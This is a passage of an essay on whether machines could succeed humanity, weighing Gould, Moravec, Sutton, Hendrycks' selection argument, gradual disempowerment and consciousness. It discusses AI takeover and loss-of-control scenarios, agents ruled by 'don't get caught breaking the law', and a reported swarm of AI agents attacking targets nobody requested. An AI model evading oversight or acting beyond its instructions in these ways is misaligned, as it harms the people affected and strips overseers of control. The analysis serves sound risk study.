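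### Limits that physics sets, and limits that remain

Physics limits computing, but the limit is far beyond today's machines. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. By Carlsmith's figures, an ideal computer could perform about 10<sup>21</sup> simple operations a second on the brain's 20 watts. On the power available to Colossus 2, it could perform about 20 million times as many operations as Colossus 2 does. The If Anyone Builds It web page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, argues that machines could come close to such physical limits and think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people. Physics may permit that, but nobody knows how to build most of what it would require.

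Machines aren't limited by the size of a skull, slow nerves, old age or the need to educate every individual from scratch. Most of the brain's other limits still apply to them in a different form. A data centre's growth is limited by its power supply rather than by the width of a pelvis, and its owners may wait years for a power station. They can add chips, whereas a brain can't add cells, but moving data among the chips takes time. These limits are looser than the brain's because owners can raise them with money and better engineering, as they have done for decades. They also give the suppliers of electricity and chips some control over the machine.

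Some limits apply to any mind, whatever it is made of. Each digit added to a password multiplies the number of possibilities by ten, so a data centre ten times as large can guess a password only one digit longer in the same time. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin a forecast, so a better forecaster can predict the weather only days further ahead, not years. Many questions also take time to answer, however fast the mind studying them. If doctors need to know whether a drug is safe after five years of use, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than they do can design a better trial, but patients will still have to take the drug for five years.

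## From more capable machines to a successor species: does the last step follow?

Jastrow expected a successor species to follow once machines surpassed people at nearly all mental work, because he thought life had been heading towards greater intelligence all along. Stephen Jay Gould rejected that reasoning in his April 1982 review of *The Enchanted Loom* for The New York Review of Books, but he accepted much of what Jastrow said about computers. Gould agreed that wit and insight might need nothing more than a vast increase in the number of circuits and connections, since more of the same can change what a thing does. He gave the example of water, which is not half boiling at 50°C but does boil when it gets hot enough.

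### Gould's bush

Gould saw no trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Insects have done very well without becoming any cleverer, and a single human gut holds more *E. coli* bacteria than there are people on Earth. Bacteria and blue-green algae account for five-sixths of life's history, and they looked much the same at the end of that period as at the beginning. Jastrow called those three billion years "invisible progress". Gould described life as a bush with millions of branches, and he thought the branch that leads to people was no more the main stem than the one that leads to aardvarks.

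The maximum brain size among animals can keep rising even if nothing drives brains to grow. Gould made a similar point about body size, which can increase through random change if the ancestors are small. The earliest animals had no brains, so their descendants could only stay that way or gain one. If brain size then changes at random in thousands of lineages, a few will end up with large brains, and the maximum will rise from time to time while most animals stay as they were.

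*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives Jastrow's argument some support. In it, Tattersall concludes that brains grew separately in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, in Asia, Europe and Africa, which we would not expect if brain growth had been a single lucky accident. On Java, average brain volume rose from 917 cc in the *Homo erectus* skulls from Sangiran to 1,148 cc in much later ones from Ngandong. In Europe, it rose from about 1,230 cc in skulls some 450,000 years old to 1,415 cc in Neanderthals.

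But the three lineages were close cousins that all walked upright and made tools, so whatever favored a larger brain in one probably favored it in the others. Brain size also grew unevenly. East African skulls show no consistent increase between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, and *Homo naledi* still had a brain of about 500 cc some 300,000 years ago. Ravens are better evidence for Jastrow, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, yet ravens match chimpanzees on some tests. Intelligence may well evolve repeatedly from different starting points, but that is a much weaker claim than an "inexorable trend".

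Even if the trend were real, natural selection would have produced it among living things, and Gould saw no reason why it should carry over to industry. "Computers do not breed," he wrote. This removes Jastrow's reason for expecting a successor, but Gould still saw a danger. He called silicon chips "the agents of our future irrelevance" and ended his review with the possibility of oblivion. A better argument for succession would have to be based on machines and the people who build them.

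### What would count as a successor?

Jastrow wrote in Time that the new species would "arise out of man" and surpass his achievements, as man had surpassed those of *Homo erectus*. That comparison combines descending from a species, displacing it and taking over its position, which can happen separately. Dogs descend from wolves, but wolves still exist. Grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels from most of England, although neither species descends from the other. Mammals neither descended from the dinosaurs nor drove them out, but replaced them as the largest land animals after an asteroid killed nearly all of them.

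Humanity's position is harder to define than that of the largest land animal, but roughly, people are the species whose decisions determine what happens to the others. Campanella (2024) compares AI developers to the common ancestors of humans and gorillas, which produced a physically weaker but cleverer species and were marginalized by it. Gorillas survive, but only where people leave them enough forest. Machines could take over humanity's position by making these decisions instead, even while billions of people went on living, perhaps comfortably.

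If a successor only has to surpass human achievements, sufficiently capable machines would qualify by definition. Jastrow seems to have meant more, since he wrote that the partnership between people and computers would not last long, but he didn't say what would happen to the people.

### Could machines be a species?

Biologists define species in several ways. In Ernst Mayr's well-known definition, animals belong to the same species if they can interbreed with one another in nature but not with outsiders. Machines don't meet this definition, but bacteria don't either, because they reproduce by dividing, and biologists still name bacterial species.

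Other definitions rely on common descent and treat a species as a separate branch of the family tree. AI models fit these definitions better, because developers often build a new model from an old one. Companies also merge models and train them on text that other models wrote, which tangles the family tree, but bacterial family trees are tangled too, because bacteria exchange genes with distant relatives. Machines are not a branch of the human family tree, because they inherit language and knowledge from people but no genes, so they could descend from us only in the sense that a pupil descends from a teacher.

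In 1976 Leigh Van Valen proposed defining a species partly by its ecological role, meaning how it gets what it needs to live. Today's models run on electricity and chips that people supply because the models are useful. Wheat also depends on people. It could hardly spread without farmers, because its grains stay on the stalk until someone harvests them, yet it is still a species. Machines could therefore count as a species while depending on people, but they could not displace people until that dependence ended.

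### Moravec's children of the mind

In 1978 Hans Moravec found computers still much stupider than people. Ten years later, in *Mind Children*, he made a fuller case for succession, based on culture rather than brain size. People already pass on a great deal through language and books that their genes don't carry. Moravec expected that machines would one day carry all of this culture, maintain themselves and build their own replacements. Culture would then no longer need human bodies, and machines that didn't have to support humans would outcompete those that did. He expected a personal computer to match the brain by about 2030, and he welcomed the machines as humanity's children.

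The argument depends heavily on machines building their own replacements, which takes far more than intelligence. A model that writes excellent software still needs mines, power stations and chip factories. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on parts from thousands of suppliers. Robots may one day run this whole chain, but until they do, people can stop the machines from reproducing by refusing to work. Comparing the machines to our children also makes the succession sound too benign, because children usually take over when their parents grow old, without having to outcompete them.

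### Sutton's four steps

In 2025 Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found the study of how machines learn from rewards, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession was inevitable. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or organization can decide for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
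3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's successors could be AI or "augmented humans", people whose abilities AI has extended. Patel accepted all four steps, but there is reason to doubt the last. Heads of government are seldom the most intelligent people in their countries. They hold power because of laws, elections, armies or family, and a cleverer rival can't simply take it from them. Sutton could answer that the differences between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. He may be right, but our power over gorillas doesn't show that machines would gain power over us, because gorillas never designed us or controlled our food supply.

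His first step shows only that a worldwide ban would be difficult, not impossible. Countries with no common government agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers could find substitutes for those chemicals, and a country that gave up advanced AI would lose much more.

Sutton describes succession as a move from replication to design. Parents make children without understanding how minds work, but he expects designers to understand the intelligence they build. Today's models don't fit, because engineers can't say what most of a model's parameters do. He also warned that a machine that absorbs what its copies have learned might also take in viruses or hidden goals and lose its mind. Machines might therefore have reasons to distrust one another, so they wouldn't necessarily all be on the same side.

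### Natural selection without breeding

Natural selection doesn't require breeding, though Gould was right that computers don't breed. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, cites three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Web browsers meet all three. Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable, its users left, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft's newer browser uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

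Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to favour selfishness. By selfishness he means behaviour that helps a design spread at the expense of others, whether intended or not. For example, an AI agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose rule is "don't break the law", so it will sometimes earn its owner more money.

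A made-up example shows how quickly such an agent could spread. Suppose 1% of agents follow the looser rule, and at each monthly update customers copy them 10% more often than the others. After 49 updates, or about four years, they are in the majority. But if fines and inspections reduced their copying by a tenth, they would slowly die out. Regulators would only have to catch enough of these agents to cancel their advantage. Hendrycks acknowledges that worldwide coordination could stop selection, though he thinks it would have to be unprecedented.

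For now, people also do most of the selecting, as farmers did when they bred cattle to be tamer than their wild ancestors. The danger is that people select for what they can see. Dog breeders wanted pugs with flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Customers who want a helpful AI may get one that is good at appearing helpful, a trait that Hendrycks expects to spread. Still, a design that is selfish in his sense need not replace anybody to spread, just as cats have spread around the world largely because people like to feed them.

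### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any machine seeking power. It says that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because none of them can run without people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of American GDP, and a state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines did most of the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to respond to what its citizens wanted.

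Each loss could lead to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use some of the money to lobby for laws that let them replace more. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that didn't. Citizens could try to resist through politics, but by then they would have less money, and AI might be shaping much of what they read.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 6%. Workers as a group would earn exactly as much as before, so their disempowerment would be relative. It would become absolute if they could no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Something like this happened to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960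 as tractors and cars took over their work.

Unlike horses, people have property and votes. They could tax the machines and live on the revenue, much as Norway funds part of its public spending from oil and gas. Norway is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and many other oil states are not democracies. This suggests that people should secure their rights before they lose their economic importance. Votes might also have less influence if a government no longer needed human soldiers, police or workers to carry out its orders.

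*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan is a good reason to work on one, but it isn't evidence that the process will continue to completion.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that machines will gain influence so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that they still call normal. Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing it into products, and the spread of those products among users. Products spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and a tool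 for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we should measure power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than its owners and still do only what they gave it the means to do.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions while hospitals were still struggling with their official prediction tools. AI companies can also adopt their own models immediately and use them to speed up research, however long hospitals take to adopt AI.

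The reply is convincing that people use these machines, but less convincing that people are giving them authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion hasn't let it prescribe drugs or run the ward. Succession would require people to hand over decisions and be unable to take them back. Usage figures don't show that this is happening, though they don't rule it out for the future. A doctor who found that the chatbot was always right might soon stop checking its answers.

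### Partners or parts

Jastrow thought that the partnership John Kemeny described between people and computers would be short, because computers were improving quickly while human evolution was nearly finished. But a partnership between very unequal species can last. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria that settled inside another cell more than a billion years ago, and both partners still need each other. By contrast, machines that learned to run their own factories and power stations would no longer need people, while people might depend on machines for almost everything.

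People and machines might still live side by side if they needed different things. The bacteria and insects Gould mentions flourish alongside cleverer animals, mostly because they compete with people for little. Gorillas have done worse because people want the same land. Machines don't need food, but they do need land and electricity, so they would compete with people for some resources, and coexistence would depend on who had the power to decide how to divide them.

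Merging with machines, as Sutton's augmented humans would, might avoid the problem because the successor would be partly us, but the human part might not last. In chess, a person working with a program could beat the program alone in the early 2000s, but programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little and may get in the way. Similarly, if the human half of a merged mind became its slowest part, competition would favour minds without a human part. People could keep merged minds human by refusing to remove that part, but they would have to accept being less competitive.

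### Slowing down on purpose

In September 2026, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the outcome is inevitable. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of its own next generation, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

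He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it for safety research.

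The response showed that support for such choices was limited. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, in Outlook India, notes that neither he nor Elon Musk, who also expressed support, endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. President Trump refused to slow down, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

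Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objected to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He suggested legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he also called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This reasoning is close to Sutton's first step. If no government can stop the others, each has a reason to continue, even if all would prefer to stop.

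A delay of a year or two could affect whether people can still control machines when the machines surpass them, though it would not settle whether that ever happens. Succession depends more on control than on the date machines surpass people.

### How likely is "likely"?

Jastrow thought a silicon successor was likely. To show what that would require, this table divides displacement by machines into four steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. The probabilities are invented to illustrate how they combine.

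| Step | Believer | Undecided | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people at nearly all mental work | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| They can then maintain and reproduce themselves without people | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| People then give up or lose control of them | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| The machines then last, and people don't regain or share humanity's position | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| **All four** | **69%** | **14%** | **1%** |

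The undecided person gives every step at least an even chance, but their estimate for the whole chain is only 14%. For the chain to be more likely than not, the four steps need to average about 84%. Becoming certain that machines will surpass people would raise the person's total to only 18%, while raising the third step, loss of control, from 50% to 90% would raise it to 26%. Progress in AI, which Jastrow relied on most, therefore adds less to the total than a change of mind about what people will do.

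The answer also depends on what "successor" means. If a machine only has to surpass human achievements, the undecided person's figure is 80%, because the other three steps no longer matter.

Chains like this can mislead. Joseph Carlsmith, who also estimated the brain's computing power, used a six-step chain in 2021 to put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticized the method because people often forget how much the earlier steps should change their view of the later ones. If machines already ran their own factories, for example, loss of control might be far more likely than it seems today. A chain also leaves out other possible successors, such as genetically altered humans, or machines that still needed human workers but gave them their orders.

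### Would anything that matters continue?

Whether a successor would be a disaster depends partly on whether it would be conscious, that is, have experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of marvellous technology in which nobody experiences anything, and compared it to a Disneyland without children.

Philosophers argued about the value of such a world long before computers existed. In 1903 the British philosopher G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. His teacher Henry Sidgwick had argued that nothing could be good except in relation to conscious life, which would make both worlds worthless. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. If he was right, unconscious machines that proved theorems and built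 cathedrals might continue something of value. But by 1912 Moore had come to think that nothing was good in itself unless it contained some feeling.

His later view seems right, at least for a change as large as replacing humanity. We value a theorem partly because somebody can understand it, and a cathedral partly because people can stand in it. Someone who disagrees has to explain why the machines' theorems would be worth having if nobody enjoyed or used them.

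Nobody knows whether machines can be conscious. The American philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind on a computer does not by itself create one, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. David Chalmers replied to doubts of this kind in 1995 by imagining that surgeons replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour would never change, so if her experience faded away, she would go on sincerely describing colours she no longer saw, which Chalmers found hard to believe.

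His argument supports consciousness only in a machine that copies the brain's organization in detail, which today's language models don't do. They have also learned from vast amounts of text written by conscious people, so they could describe feelings convincingly whether or not they had any.

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to celebrate AIs as their offspring or be horrified by them. But calling a machine our offspring can't make it conscious. Patel objected that kinship would not be enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody should want to hand the future to them. He wanted people to give AIs good values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on those values, though he thought any change should be voluntary.

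A conscious successor could also be miserable, and even a happy one would not compensate people who lost their homes or lives to it. If the successor weren't conscious, the loss would be greater and might go unnoticed, because the machines could still write about enjoying life and there might be nobody left to question whether they did.
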